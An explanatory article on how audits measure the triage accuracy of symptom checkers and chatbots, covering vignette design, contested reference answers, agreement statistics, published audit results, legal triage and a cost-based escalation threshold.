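# Auditing AI Triage Advice When the Correct Answer Is Contested

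## What does an audit of triage advice measure?

A triage audit tests a system that advises people, such as a medical symptom checker or a chatbot. Testers give the system short written cases, record how soon it recommends acting and where it sends the person, and compare that advice with an answer experts chose beforehand. Researchers developed the method for symptom checkers, which are websites and apps where people without medical training enter their symptoms, and now also use it on chatbots.

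"Triage" first meant sorting the wounded. Slaw's *Triage* (2013), a column in a Canadian online law magazine, quotes a dictionary definition in which medics rank battle and disaster victims so that as many as possible survive. Emergency rooms use the word for ranking patients by urgency. A person at home uses a symptom checker to decide whether to go somewhere for care, and isn't ranked against other patients.

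### Triage and diagnosis

Triage here means advising someone whether to seek care, how soon, and from which kind of institution. This description comes from *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers and Diagnostic Decision Support* (Kopka and Feufel, 2026), a proposed standard for such audits. A triage level is a step on an urgency scale, such as emergency, within 24 to 48 hours, within weeks, or self-care. Diagnosis means naming the underlying condition.

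Suppose someone slips on the stairs, and their ankle swells badly and hurts to stand on. The cause could be a torn ligament or a broken bone, and it usually takes an X-ray to tell which. On both its *Broken ankle* and *Sprains and strains* pages, the British health service (NHS) recommends contacting NHS 111, an urgent advice line, for these signs. If the toes are also numb and turning blue, it recommends going to the emergency department. In both situations, the advice applies before anyone knows what is wrong with the ankle. Even a diagnosis of "broken ankle" would not settle the urgency, since it covers both a bone sticking out through the skin and a break so minor that it may need no treatment.

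A system can therefore get the diagnosis right and the triage wrong, or the reverse. Chambers, Cantrell and colleagues (2019) reviewed 27 studies in *Digital and online symptom checkers and health assessment/triage services* and treated a correct diagnosis and the ability to tell high from low urgency as two separate kinds of accuracy. In *Triage Accuracy of Symptom Checker Apps*, Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues (2022) ran 45 cases through 22 symptom checkers. The apps listed the correct diagnosis first in 234 evaluations, but gave the wrong triage level in 88 of those (38%).

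### From written case to score

The testers start by writing or collecting vignettes, which are short written cases that they give to the system. A vignette is usually a few sentences with the person's age, symptoms and how long the trouble has lasted. *Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015), the audit that most later ones copy, used 45 vignettes, with conditions ranging from a blood clot in the lung to a common cold.

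Each vignette needs a reference answer, which the audit treats as correct and medical papers often call the gold standard. In 2015 two physicians rated every case separately and discussed their disagreements. Kopka and Feufel note that other teams have relied on a single physician, recordings of telephone triage, or their own judgement. The term "gold standard" overstates how reliable some of these answers are. Many vignettes describe fictitious patients, so their reference answers are expert opinions that can't be checked against outcomes, such as whether waiting did any harm.

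Next, someone enters the cases. A symptom checker often asks questions that the vignette doesn't answer, so the tester has to guess or skip them. In *Controlling Inputter Variability in Vignette Studies Assessing Web-Based Symptom Checkers* (Meczner, 2024), groups of three testers put 114 vignettes through the same company's checker. When the testers could interpret the vignettes freely, all three received the same triage level for 42% of them. With a prescribed main complaint and strict rules for answering follow-up questions, the figure was 64%. Each group used a different release of the software, so the instructions may not explain the whole gain, but the accuracy an audit reports for a system clearly depends partly on who enters the cases. With a chatbot, the tester can paste in the whole vignette, but results can still vary because identical text can produce different replies.

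The testers must also map each reply to a triage level. Auditors have used scales with two to nine levels, and the advice may not fit the chosen scale. For example, it may be unclear whether an urgent care clinic counts as emergency care. Some apps could rule out an emergency without specifying whether the person needed a doctor, and Schmieding and colleagues counted such replies as wrong. Where an app attached different advice to each diagnosis on its list, they used the advice for the top diagnosis, whereas Semigran and colleagues had used the most urgent advice on the list. Testers can avoid the problem with a language model by requiring a fixed format. The *Safety Audit of a Large Language Model for Lay Self-Triage* required the model to return its recommendation as a coded action with a time attached.

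After that, the scoring is arithmetic. The table gives invented results for 100 cases on a scale of three levels.

| Advice from the system | Reference answer: emergency | Reference answer: non-emergency care | Reference answer: self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 15 | 8 | 2 |
| Non-emergency care | 4 | 36 | 13 |
| Self-care | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Total cases | 20 | 50 | 30 |

Accuracy is the share of cases in which the advice matches the reference answer. The diagonal contains 15 + 36 + 15 = 66 matches out of 100 cases, so accuracy is 66%. Under-triage is advice less urgent than the reference answer, and it occurs in 4 + 1 + 6 = 11 cases. Over-triage is advice that is more urgent, and it occurs in 8 + 2 + 13 = 23 cases. The safety rate is the share of cases in which the advice is at least as urgent as the reference answer. This includes the 66 matches and the 23 over-triaged cases, so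 the safety rate is 89%.

*Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* reports an audit of a symptom checker over 390 trials. The checker's advice matched the recommended urgency in 356 trials, was above it in 9 and was below it in 25. Accuracy, the share of trials that matched, was 91%. The safety rate, the share at or above the recommended urgency, was 94%.

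The safety rate is easy to misread because it counts only under-triage as an error. A system that always answered "emergency" would have a safety rate of 100%, but its accuracy on the invented cases would be 20%. According to Schmieding and colleagues, one real app, iTriage, always advised emergency care in the 2015 data. The safety rate also depends on the mix of cases. No advice can be less urgent than self-care, so every self-care case counts as safe whatever the system recommends. In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, accuracy on the self-care cases was 49%, while the safety rate was 100%. The safety rate across all cases was 83%, but it drops to 75% when the self-care cases are excluded.

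These figures also don't measure how far off the advice was. In the invented table, one person with an emergency is told that self-care is enough. That error adds one to the under-triage count, the same as sending home someone who should have seen a doctor that week.

### How far the experts agree

All of these scores depend on the reference answers, so it matters how often independent experts would have chosen the same ones. One measure is the percentage of cases on which two experts agree, though they would agree on some cases even if they assigned labels at random. Kappa measures agreement between raters after subtracting the agreement expected by chance.

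Say two clinicians sort the same 100 vignettes into emergency, non-emergency care and self-care, and choose the same level for 70. The first clinician uses the three labels for 20%, 60% and 20% of the cases, the second for 20%, 50% and 30%. If both had dealt out their labels blindly in those proportions, they would have coincided on "emergency" in 0.20 × 0.20 = 4% of cases, on "non-emergency care" in 0.60 × 0.50 = 30%, and on "self-care" in 0.20 × 0.30 = 6%. Chance alone accounts for 40% agreement. Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most there could have been:

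kappa = (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.5

The clinicians achieved half of the possible agreement beyond chance, a kappa of 0.5. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, find kappa more intuitive in terms of disagreement. In those terms, the clinicians disagreed on 30% of cases, half of the 60% expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

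Kappa can differ considerably between panels with the same raw agreement. If most of the vignettes had been of one kind, so that chance agreement was 60%, the same 70% raw agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.25. Researchers often label ranges of kappa, and Meczner used a common scale in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". The testers' agreement on triage rose from moderate (0.51) to substantial (0.71) under strict instructions. These labels are conventions and add no information to the number. Two clinicians with the same training can make the same mistake, so their answers can be wrong even when kappa is high.

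### Why a reference answer may be in doubt

A low kappa on a panel shows that the experts disagree, but not why. The vignette may lack a fact that the answer depends on, one of the experts may have made a mistake, or competent experts may have read the same facts correctly and still reached different answers. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026), which deals with factual errors in medical text, points out that anyone interpreting a benchmark's results needs to know where the disagreement in its labels came from.

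If the ankle vignette doesn't mention the toes, one clinician might assume they are fine and recommend rest at home, while another might not assume this and recommend a call to NHS 111. Adding a line about the toes may resolve the disagreement. Schmieding and colleagues concede that their own vignettes contain so little information that several answers might count as correct. In *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark of urgency judgements, the adjudication prompt for 217 ambiguous cases says that the adjudicator must name the information that would resolve the disagreement, but must still choose a single label using only the facts given.

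Suppose the vignette does mention numb toes and one clinician misses it. That is an error, which the clinician would presumably correct on a second look. *VariErr NLI* (2024) turns the second look into a procedure. Its annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and wrote a reason for each label. A month or more later, they reviewed their own reasons and everyone else's. If an annotator no longer accepted their own reason for a label, that label counted as an error. The remaining labels counted as valid, even where they conflicted. A panel of clinicians could follow the same procedure, since nothing about it is specific to language.

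Two clinicians can still disagree about the ankle when they have the full facts and all the time they like, even if neither has overlooked anything. One wants it examined tonight because a missed fracture may heal badly. The other would wait two days because most such injuries settle at home and a needless visit has drawbacks too. *Decide less, communicate more* (2025) describes the same kind of disagreement among medical experts who were checking health claims. For example, one expert might call the false claim that pineapple juice clears up sinus trouble within days a minor inaccuracy, because the juice may help slowly, while another might call it a harmful falsehood. The experts understood such claims in the same way but applied different standards to them.

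A question is contested only when competent experts with the same facts give different answers and can defend them. Such disagreement may be common. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people chose between chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those. Choosing between chatbot answers is a looser task than judging urgency, so the proportion may be different for clinicians. Whatever the proportion, if auditors pick one defensible answer as the reference, a system that gives the other loses marks for giving the minority answer.

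A missing fact is not always easy to tell apart from a contested question. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026), a study of questions about the records of patients with a blood cancer, has separate categories for an annotator's minor slip and for substantively different clinical conclusions. But it puts records with too little information in the same category as questions with more than one defensible reading. For triage advice, it seems better to ask whether the person could have supplied the fact. People can look at their own toes, so the vignette should describe them, but they can't take an X-ray at home, and two experts may reasonably differ over how cautious to be without one.

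### Legal triage

Legal triage means telling a person how soon a legal problem needs action and which kind of help to seek. Identifying the legal issue and judging the merits is the legal counterpart of diagnosis. For example, if a tenant gets a letter from the landlord's lawyers with a hearing date next Tuesday, anyone who reads it can see that the tenant needs advice before then, even though working out whether the landlord has a good case could take a lawyer hours.

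Legal aid bodies already sort problems before anyone has decided the merits. *Is access for all really access to justice?* (Cipants, Graham and Steele, 2023) describes how Legal Aid NSW replaced its drop-in clinics, where people queued from early morning and latecomers went home without advice. Intake staff now consider how serious the problem's impact is and how vulnerable the client is before booking advice from a lawyer. A risk of prison or of losing one's home counts as high impact. People with a low-impact problem and no sign of vulnerability generally receive self-help information, and the rest get an appointment.

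Legal triage depends on more than urgency. Butler, Coumarelos and McDonald (2019), in *Triage*, also list severity and complexity, and *Developing a triage framework*, a discussion paper written for Legal Aid NSW, adds the client's disadvantages and capabilities and the help available. An organisation with too few lawyers needs such criteria to decide which clients get one. A chatbot doesn't allocate lawyers, so an audit of its advice could assess only how soon it tells people to seek help and where. But the right place to seek help depends on local rules. Some criminal lawyers at Legal Aid NSW wanted a shorter list of priority clients than the one in the new model, to match the rules for their court duty work. The organisation then allowed a separate list for each area of law, which confused the intake staff, and in 2023 it went back to a single list. The problem is milder in medicine, but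 the correct triage level can still differ between countries' health systems.

The argument for applying the medical method to legal advice is that people seeking help in either field are in a similar position. They must decide what to do from an incomplete account, before a doctor has examined the ankle or a lawyer has read the lease. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026) points out that people already ask ChatGPT about real legal proceedings and must judge the advice themselves. A vignette reproduces this position fairly well in both fields. The method should transfer most easily where a court date or a threatened loss determines how urgent the problem is. It will be harder to apply where the deadline is itself a point of law, because the lawyers writing the reference answers may disagree about how long the person has.

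## What have audits of symptom checkers and chatbots found?

In the best-known audits, symptom checkers gave the right triage advice for about half to three fifths of the test vignettes, and that share barely changed between 2015 and 2020. Early language models scored a little higher. Both often advise seeking care when someone could safely stay at home. Accuracy varies widely between tools, and a tool that scores well on vignettes doesn't necessarily improve the decisions of the people who use it.

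### The 2015 audit and the physicians

Semigran and colleagues tested 23 free English-language symptom checkers with 45 vignettes. A third of the vignettes described emergencies, a third called for non-emergency care and a third were suitable for self-care. Each run entered one vignette into one tool. Some tools offered only a diagnosis or only triage advice, so there were 770 runs for diagnosis and 532 for triage. The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 34% of the diagnosis runs and among their first 20 in 58%. They gave appropriate triage advice in 57% of the triage runs.

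The tools' triage advice was appropriate in 80% of emergency runs, 55% of non-emergency runs and 33% of self-care runs, so they mostly erred by being too cautious. Individual tools scored between 33% and 78%. Recommending emergency care every time, as iTriage did, gives a score near the bottom of that range. The audit tested each tool on at most 45 vignettes, so the margins of error are wide (19% to 48% for the lowest scorer, 64% to 91% for the highest). The best tool was clearly better than the worst, but the results are too imprecise to rank the ones in between with much confidence.

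The same team later gave the 45 cases to 234 internal medicine physicians, with at least 20 working on each case. Harvard Medical School's *Doc Versus Machine* reports that the physicians listed the correct diagnosis first 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the symptom checkers. They listed it in their top three 84% of the time, compared with 51%. The gap was widest for severe and uncommon conditions. For very complicated problems, Corewell Health, a US hospital group, reports 79% for physicians and 24% for symptom checkers.

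This comparison covers only diagnosis, so it doesn't show how well the physicians would have triaged the same cases. If physicians are anything like the apps, we can't infer that from their diagnoses either. Schmieding and colleagues found that the apps' diagnostic accuracy in 2015 explained less than 2% of the variation in their triage accuracy.

### Five years later

In 2020 Schmieding and colleagues repeated the audit on 22 apps with the same reference answers. The median app triaged 55.8% of cases correctly, close to the 59.1% in 2015, but the direction of the errors had changed. The table covers only the apps that could recommend all three triage levels.

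| Result | 2015 (11 apps) | 2020 (17 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies: advised emergency care | 79% | 57% |
| Emergencies: advised self-care | 4% | 3% |
| Non-emergency cases: advised non-emergency care | 58% | 72% |
| Non-emergency cases: advised emergency care | 32% | 13% |
| Self-care cases: advised self-care | 46% | 46% |
| Self-care cases: advised emergency care | 18% | 3% |

In 2015 these apps over-triaged almost three times as often as they under-triaged. By 2020 the two kinds of error were nearly equal in number (131 and 118). The apps sent far fewer people to the emergency department needlessly, but they also missed more than 40% of the emergencies. They recommended non-emergency care in 80 of the 86 misses and self-care in the other six. Non-emergency care is better advice than self-care in these cases, but someone with a blood clot in the lung who books an appointment for later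 in the week is still in danger.

Some developers may have made their apps less cautious, but the two samples contain mostly different apps. Only eight of the 15 triaging tools from 2015 were still available, and five of those eight had improved overall. The 2020 team also left out apps with few downloads or poor reviews. The new scoring rule for apps that attach separate advice to each diagnosis could also have contributed, but it affected only three apps, and two of them, K Health and WebMD, never recommended self-care and so aren't in the table.

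An Australian audit published in 2020 also found that tools missed many emergencies. *The diagnostic and triage accuracy of digital and online symptom checker tools* (Wallace, Chan and colleagues, 2022) includes it in a systematic review. The audit tested 36 symptom checkers, 19 of which gave triage advice, on 48 vignettes, some about conditions specific to Australia. The tools listed the correct diagnosis first in 36% of tests. Their triage advice was right in 49%, with individual tools ranging from 17% to 61%. Part of the gap between that 49% and the 57% reported in 2015 may come from the scale, since the Australian audit had four triage levels and therefore more ways to be wrong. When Schmieding and colleagues regrouped its results into emergencies and non-emergencies, the median tool correctly identified 61.5% of the emergencies and 95.5% of the non-emergencies.

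Diagnosis appears to have improved. The median app in the 2020 follow-up put the correct diagnosis first in 45.5% of cases, up from 35.5%. However, the vignettes had been public for five years, and Schmieding and colleagues point out that developers may have trained their apps on them.

Laypeople's results on the same vignettes give a more useful benchmark than a perfect score. The median layperson judged correctly whether a case was an emergency 82% of the time, and recognised 73% of the emergencies. Only four of the 22 apps did better. On whether a case needed professional care at all, the median layperson was right 76% of the time, and five apps did better. No app beat the laypeople on both questions. However, the laypeople recognised fewer than half of the cases in which self-care was enough, so they could still benefit from help.

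### Why the reviews give such wide ranges

Several systematic reviews have pooled such results. Chambers and colleagues, whose search ended in 2018, concluded that the evidence on patient safety was weak and that algorithms tended to be more cautious than health professionals. Wallace and colleagues found ten studies, and in the six that measured triage, average accuracy ranged from 49% to 90%. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) covered 19 studies. In the 14 that tested symptom checkers, average accuracy ranged from 26% to 88%, and the accuracy of individual tools ranged from 11.5% to 90%.

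These ranges are hard to interpret because the reviews seem to define accuracy differently. Both of the later reviews include a 2020 study by Gilbert and colleagues, which used 200 primary care vignettes. Wallace and colleagues list its average triage accuracy as 90.1%, and Kopka and colleagues list it as 25.9%. The first figure is probably the share of safe advice and the second the share of exact matches. The study reported both safety and accuracy, and with its six triage levels, a tool can easily be one level off without putting anyone at risk. If this explanation is right, the top of the range in Wallace and colleagues' review reflects caution rather than accuracy. The difference in definitions would also help explain why the checker Symptomate has triage scores as far apart as 11.5% and 77.8%.

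Scores also depend on the test cases. WebMD's checker listed the correct diagnosis first for 3% of a group of patients with hepatitis C and for 53% of the Australian vignettes. The finding that tools do best on emergencies doesn't hold for some conditions. In a test with 42 vignettes about eye problems, WebMD correctly triaged 39% of the emergencies and 88% of the non-urgent cases. Someone choosing a symptom checker can't learn much from a single published percentage unless their problem resembles the test cases.

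Kopka and colleagues also compared symptom checkers with language models and laypeople. Language models scored between 58% and 76% overall, and laypeople between 47% and 62%.

| Triage level | Symptom checkers | Language models | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 74.5% | 66.7% | 67.9% |
| Non-emergency care | 69.7% | 94.1% | 70.8% |
| Self-care | 42.1% | 10.8% | 35.6% |

The language models recommended seeing a doctor for nearly everything short of an emergency, and for some emergencies as well, so their overall score depends heavily on the mix of cases. With equal numbers of all three kinds, the averages in the table would give them 57%. Without the self-care cases, they would get 80%. The models might have helped someone who already knew they needed care and was only deciding whether to go to the emergency department, but they would nearly always have advised someone who was unsure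 about seeing a doctor to see one.

These numbers are now mostly of historical interest because the models date from the period between GPT-3 and GPT-4. The self-care figure for language models also comes from only two studies. Kopka and colleagues judged that 17 of the 19 studies they reviewed had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because the researchers used invented, clear-cut cases.

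### Tests from 2026

*CARE-Bench* (Hua, Na and Ayubcha, 2026) tested 11 newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Its cases come closer to how people write to a chatbot, because the patient reveals information in up to three instalments. After each one, the right action may be to ask for more information, or to recommend self-care, non-urgent care or urgent care. The models received only the patient's words in the first test; in the second, they also received a short instruction to be brief, safe and action-oriented. GPT-5.5 then classified each free-text reply as one of the four actions.

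GPT-5.5 chose the right action 48% of the time without the instruction and 56% with it. Claude Opus 4.7 did so 50% of the time without it and 62% with it. The most common failure was not asking for missing facts. When the patient hadn't yet said enough, the 11 models asked for more in only 19% of cases, or 33.5% with the instruction. They did much better once they had all the information. On the final instalment of each publicly released test case, with the instruction, GPT-5.5 was right 81% of the time and Claude Opus 4.7 85%. An audit that presents complete vignettes would test only that last stage and miss most of the failures.

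The instruction also reduced the share of urgent cases in which GPT-5.5 failed to recommend urgent care from 16% to 10%. But in cases that didn't call for professional care, it increased how often the model recommended such care too early or unnecessarily, from 43% to 57%. In a separate test, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of clear emergencies, far more than GPT-5.5 did with or without the instruction.

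The percentages are best treated as approximate. GPT-5.5 drafted the cases and proposed the reference answers, and a doctoral candidate in public health and a medical trainee reviewed the doubtful ones. A panel of experienced clinicians might have answered some of them differently. Hua and colleagues also capped replies at roughly 225 words, which may have affected 14% of those written without the instruction. The cap would lower the score of a chatbot that leaves its recommendation until the end.

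*Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (Heerschap, Foote and colleagues, 2026) tested two tools on a much larger set, 10,030 emergency department cases from hospital records. The tools assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, a five-step scale that emergency departments use to rank arrivals. The better tool, a language model with a prompt, matched the reference level in 57.5% of cases. It chose a less urgent level in 13% and a more urgent one in 29%. Among patients whose reference level was the most urgent, it chose a less urgent level for 67%, almost always by one step. Everyone in these records had already gone to the hospital, so the test can't show whether the model would have sent the right people there.

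Their second tool combined a language model with triage rules and did worse, at 43%. *ALLMTS* (2026), from the Polish company Vstorm and Wrocław University of Science and Technology, reports a better result for a system that makes a language model work through the guidelines nurses use for telephone triage. The system was 95% accurate, compared with 47% for a language model on its own. On a subset of 50 scenarios, it scored 98% and a panel of five nurses scored 94%. The developers were testing their own product, and if the reference answers follow the same guidelines, the result may partly measure how faithfully the system applies them. Still, the contrast between the two tools suggests that accuracy depends heavily on which rules a developer adds and how the model uses them.

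Bontrup (2026), in *Triage Accuracy of Jev and Open-Weight System One Decision Models*, tested 16 models that assign a probability to each triage level instead of writing a reply, so auditors don't have to interpret free text. The best models triaged 72% of 233 synthetic cases correctly. On 10,000 real cases, their answers matched those of an existing triage algorithm 56% of the time, but the algorithm can be wrong too, so this doesn't measure accuracy. Bontrup sees more promise in recognising emergencies early. With an accepted error margin of 5%, the best model could decide whether about half of users had an emergency after only a few questions. The rest would need to complete the usual assessment.

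Results like these go out of date quickly. All 11 models in *CARE-Bench* predate August 2026, and the model behind a chatbot can change within months. OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant in May, according to its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*. OpenAI's own health evaluations apply physician-written criteria to realistic conversations. The combined score covers several qualities, including whether the model escalates appropriately, so an improvement doesn't show how many people would get the right triage level.

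### From the advice to the person's decision

The figures so far measure what a system recommends, but the user still has to describe the problem, find the recommendation in the reply, believe it and act on it. *CARE-Bench* gives an example of how the recommendation can be hard to find. A user writes only that they feel dizzy and asks what to do. ChatGPT's reply starts with advice to sit or lie down, then gives a long list of reasons to call 911. The questions needed to decide what the user should do come only at the end, and a dizzy person may not read that far.

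In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how people's choices changed after they read the advice. In their randomised trial, 600 participants in Germany without professional medical training each read one of 27 vignettes, which real people had written while deciding whether and where to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's visit and self-care, then chose again after seeing the result from either ChatGPT or Ada, one of the best-performing symptom checkers.

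Participants' accuracy rose from 53.2% to 64.5% after they saw Ada's result, but stayed about the same with ChatGPT, at 54.8% before and 54.2% after. The difference came mainly from the self-care cases. The Ada group recognised 37% of these, up from 13%, and the ChatGPT group recognised 8%, down from 16%. Both groups recognised more emergencies afterwards, but these gains were not statistically significant.

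Ada alone had solved 19 of the 27 cases (70%), so its users got only part of the benefit. Most participants kept their first answer, including 73% of those who saw Ada's result and 83% of those who saw ChatGPT's. Interviews with 24 other people suggest some reasons. Several found ChatGPT's advice too generic to follow. Others became more worried when the tool contradicted them. One participant had been fairly sure that the symptoms weren't urgent until ChatGPT listed the worst diagnoses first. Worried participants sometimes opted for more urgent care just to end the uncertainty, which can't be predicted from the tool's accuracy alone.

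The trial took place in March 2024, so its result for ChatGPT may not hold for current models. The researchers also entered the symptoms themselves, and participants saw only the result. In ordinary use, people may leave out a crucial detail or misunderstand a follow-up question, but they can also ask what the advice means, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT would do better or worse than it did in the trial.

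### Patients with real symptoms

The participants in the trial were also reading about someone else's symptoms. Pain or fear could change both what people tell a system and how they respond to it. Studies with patients are rare. In the review by Kopka and colleagues, three of the 14 studies of symptom checkers let patients enter their own symptoms, and none of the four studies of language models did.

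Some studies recruit patients in emergency departments, where they are easy to find. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy and Usability of a Symptom Checker*, Fraser, Cohan and colleagues (2022) studied emergency department patients using a checker and noted that there was little evidence on direct use for urgent conditions. In *A Symptom-Checker for Adult Patients Visiting an Interdisciplinary Emergency Care Center*, Meer, Rahm and colleagues (2024), whose lead author was from the software company In4medicine, examined safety in a similar setting. They describe the earlier safety data as limited and the samples as small. Both studies use real patients instead of invented ones, but they can include only people who decided to come in. They miss people who stayed at home with a serious condition, for whom wrong advice would be most dangerous.

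It's also unclear how often patients follow a system's advice. Chambers and colleagues found very little evidence on this. *User-Initiated Symptom Assessment With an Electronic Symptom Checker* cites a sample of nearly 500 users in which about three in four followed the advice. This can be consistent with a trial in which most people stuck to their first answer, because someone who was already going to see a doctor also counts as following advice to see one. Xi (2026), writing for the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises an evaluation by Cotte and colleagues that looked at people's intentions and actual care after they used an AI tool. The evaluation found less uncertainty and more appropriate use of care.

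To find out whether a tool's advice harms anyone, researchers would have to follow up everyone who used it, including those who stayed at home, and compare them with similar people who decided without it. Kopka and colleagues suggest randomised field experiments that compare symptom checkers with alternatives such as telephone triage. Schmieding and colleagues would keep vignette audits as a quick first stage that researchers can repeat whenever the software changes. They would then test the best tools on real patients.

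## Can advice be safe when the diagnosis is wrong?

Advice can be safe when the diagnosis is wrong, because different conditions often call for the same action. Suppose a man of 55 feels a tight pain in his chest an hour after carrying boxes upstairs. It could be a heart attack, a blood clot in the lung or a collapsed lung, and nobody can reliably tell these apart from a description typed into a phone. Each would be a reason to call an ambulance. If a symptom checker names a heart attack and tells him to call one, but the cause turns out to be a clot, he still gets to hospital, where doctors can find the clot.

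Advice can be unsafe even when the diagnosis is correct, because the same condition can be mild or severe. A chatbot might correctly identify an asthma attack and recommend the usual inhaler and some rest, which is dangerous for someone too breathless to finish a sentence.

In *Accuracy of online symptom checkers and the potential impact on service utilisation*, Ceney and colleagues (2021) found that symptom checkers were most accurate at triaging emergencies, even though they were least accurate at diagnosing them. They ran 50 vignettes through 12 tools and took the reference answers from British clinical guidelines. The tools put the correct diagnosis first in 31% of emergencies and 47% of self-care cases, but gave the right triage level in 71% of emergencies and 49% of self-care cases. The diagnosis figures may be too low, since they seem to include three tools that gave only triage advice,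 but that wouldn't explain why the two trends run in opposite directions.

Asking more questions also seemed to help with diagnosis but not with triage. The number of questions accounted for 71% of the variation between tools in diagnostic accuracy, but only 13% of the variation in triage accuracy. These figures are rough because they come from a dozen tools at most. Still, it makes sense that a tool would need many questions to tell a heart attack from a clot but only a few to establish that the pain could be either.

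### The escalation threshold

If the diagnosis doesn't determine whether advice is safe, we need another way to judge it. Let p be the chance that the case is urgent, M the loss from missing an urgent case, and O the loss from escalating needlessly. Two of the four possible outcomes are mistakes.

| | The case is urgent | The case isn't urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate | No avoidable cost | O |
| Wait | M | No avoidable cost |

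On average, waiting costs pM and escalating costs (1 − p)O. Escalating is therefore better when:

pM > (1 − p)O

Multiplying out the right-hand side gives pM > O − pO. Adding pO to both sides gives p(O + M) > O, and so:

p > O / (O + M)

If missing an urgent case is twenty times as bad as a needless escalation, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. If 21 people have identical symptoms and one of them is seriously ill, sending them all to hospital causes twenty needless trips, while keeping them all at home causes one miss, which is equally bad. If the proportion of serious cases is any higher, it is better to send everyone.

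*Should Malaria Treatment Be Guided by a Point of Care Rapid Test* traces the rule to a 1975 article by Pauker and Kassirer about when to treat a patient who may not have the disease, and notes that the rule also covers referral to a higher level of care. *The threshold model revisited* sets out the original version, which assigns a value to each of the four outcomes. M is then the difference that treatment makes to someone who has the disease, and O is the harm it does to someone who doesn't. The threshold can be very low or very high. According to *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, doctors may treat malaria even when it isn't very probable, because it can kill quickly, but want to be nearly certain of cancer before they start chemotherapy.

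Applying the rule to the man with chest pain shows why the most likely diagnosis can be a poor guide. Say the chances are 76% for a pulled muscle, 18% for acid reflux, 3% for a heart attack, 2% for a clot and 1% for a collapsed lung. A tool that answers "pulled muscle" will usually be right, but the man should still go to hospital, because p is the sum over all the urgent conditions, and that sum of 6% is above the threshold of 4.8%. None of the three urgent conditions would pass the threshold alone. For a possible heart attack, M is probably far more than twenty times O, which would strengthen the case for going.

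Three triage levels require two thresholds, one for seeing a doctor at all and one for going to the emergency department. Each has its own M and O. A visit to a family doctor usually costs less than a trip to hospital, so it can be worth recommending at lower suspicion.

### Why a high safety rate can mislead

The safety rate ignores O, so it gives a needless trip to hospital no weight, while accuracy gives it the same weight as a missed emergency. Few people would accept either weighting. The table breaks down the results of the Ceney audit, with the last two columns calculated from the published counts.

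| Reference answer | Results | Accuracy | Safety rate | Too urgent | Not urgent enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency (within an hour) | 149 | 71.1% | 71.8% | 1 | 42 |
| Urgent (within 24 hours) | 96 | 52.1% | 70.8% | 18 | 28 |
| Non-urgent | 63 | 54.0% | 87.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Self-care | 141 | 48.9% | 100% | 72 | 0 |
| All | 449 | 57.7% | 82.6% | 112 | 78 |

Advice in the self-care row is safe by definition, so it raises the overall rate and helps to hide the 42 of 149 emergencies that the tools under-triaged. Someone who reads "83% safe" on a product page would probably not guess that the tools rated more than a quarter of emergencies as less urgent than they were.

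A tool that sent everyone to hospital would always have a safety rate of 100%, but its accuracy on these cases would be 33%. It might still be the better tool by the escalation rule. It would make 300 needless escalations and no misses, while the real tools made 112 needless escalations and 78 misses. If all errors in the same direction are equally bad, sending everyone to hospital is better if a miss is more than about two and a half times as bad as a needless escalation.

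That result depends on the test cases, a third of which were emergencies. The proportion is presumably much lower among people looking up symptoms at home. If it were 1 in 100, sending everyone to hospital would cause 99 needless trips for each emergency caught. With M at twenty times O, even sending nobody would be better than sending everyone. The calculation also gives a needless visit to a pharmacist the same weight as a needless ambulance, which makes the tool that always chooses hospital look better than it should.

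Audits don't all define safety the same way either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reviewed four studies of rule-based tools in real clinics. One of them, from Finland, reported a safe triage rate of 97.6% for a tool that matched the nurse's assessment in 53.7% of cases. The study counted some advice as safe even though it was less urgent than the nurse's. If safe advice has to be at least as urgent as the nurse's, the rate drops to 82.8%. The looser definition can be defended, because advice can be one step too low without endangering anyone. The Finnish team individually reviewed 21 critical assessments and found none in which the tool had compromised a patient's safety. But a reader comparing products would need to know which definition each developer used.

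### Cautious advice and its costs

The main argument for caution is that an unnecessary visit wastes an evening, while an untreated clot can kill. A tool's estimate of p is also uncertain, because it can't examine the person, who may have left out the most important symptom.

An escalation can be right even if nothing turns out to be wrong. *Regional Virtual Acute Care Helpline in Singapore* reports on a telephone service that referred 397 callers to the emergency department. The hospital admitted 148 of them (37%) and sent 157 home (40%), and the rest didn't come within three days. The study classes the 157 as over-triage. But if 37% of a group need a hospital bed, nearly any plausible threshold would justify referring the whole group. Measuring over-triage by what happened later mixes poor judgement with ordinary uncertainty. A reference answer based only on what the caller could have reported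 avoids this problem.

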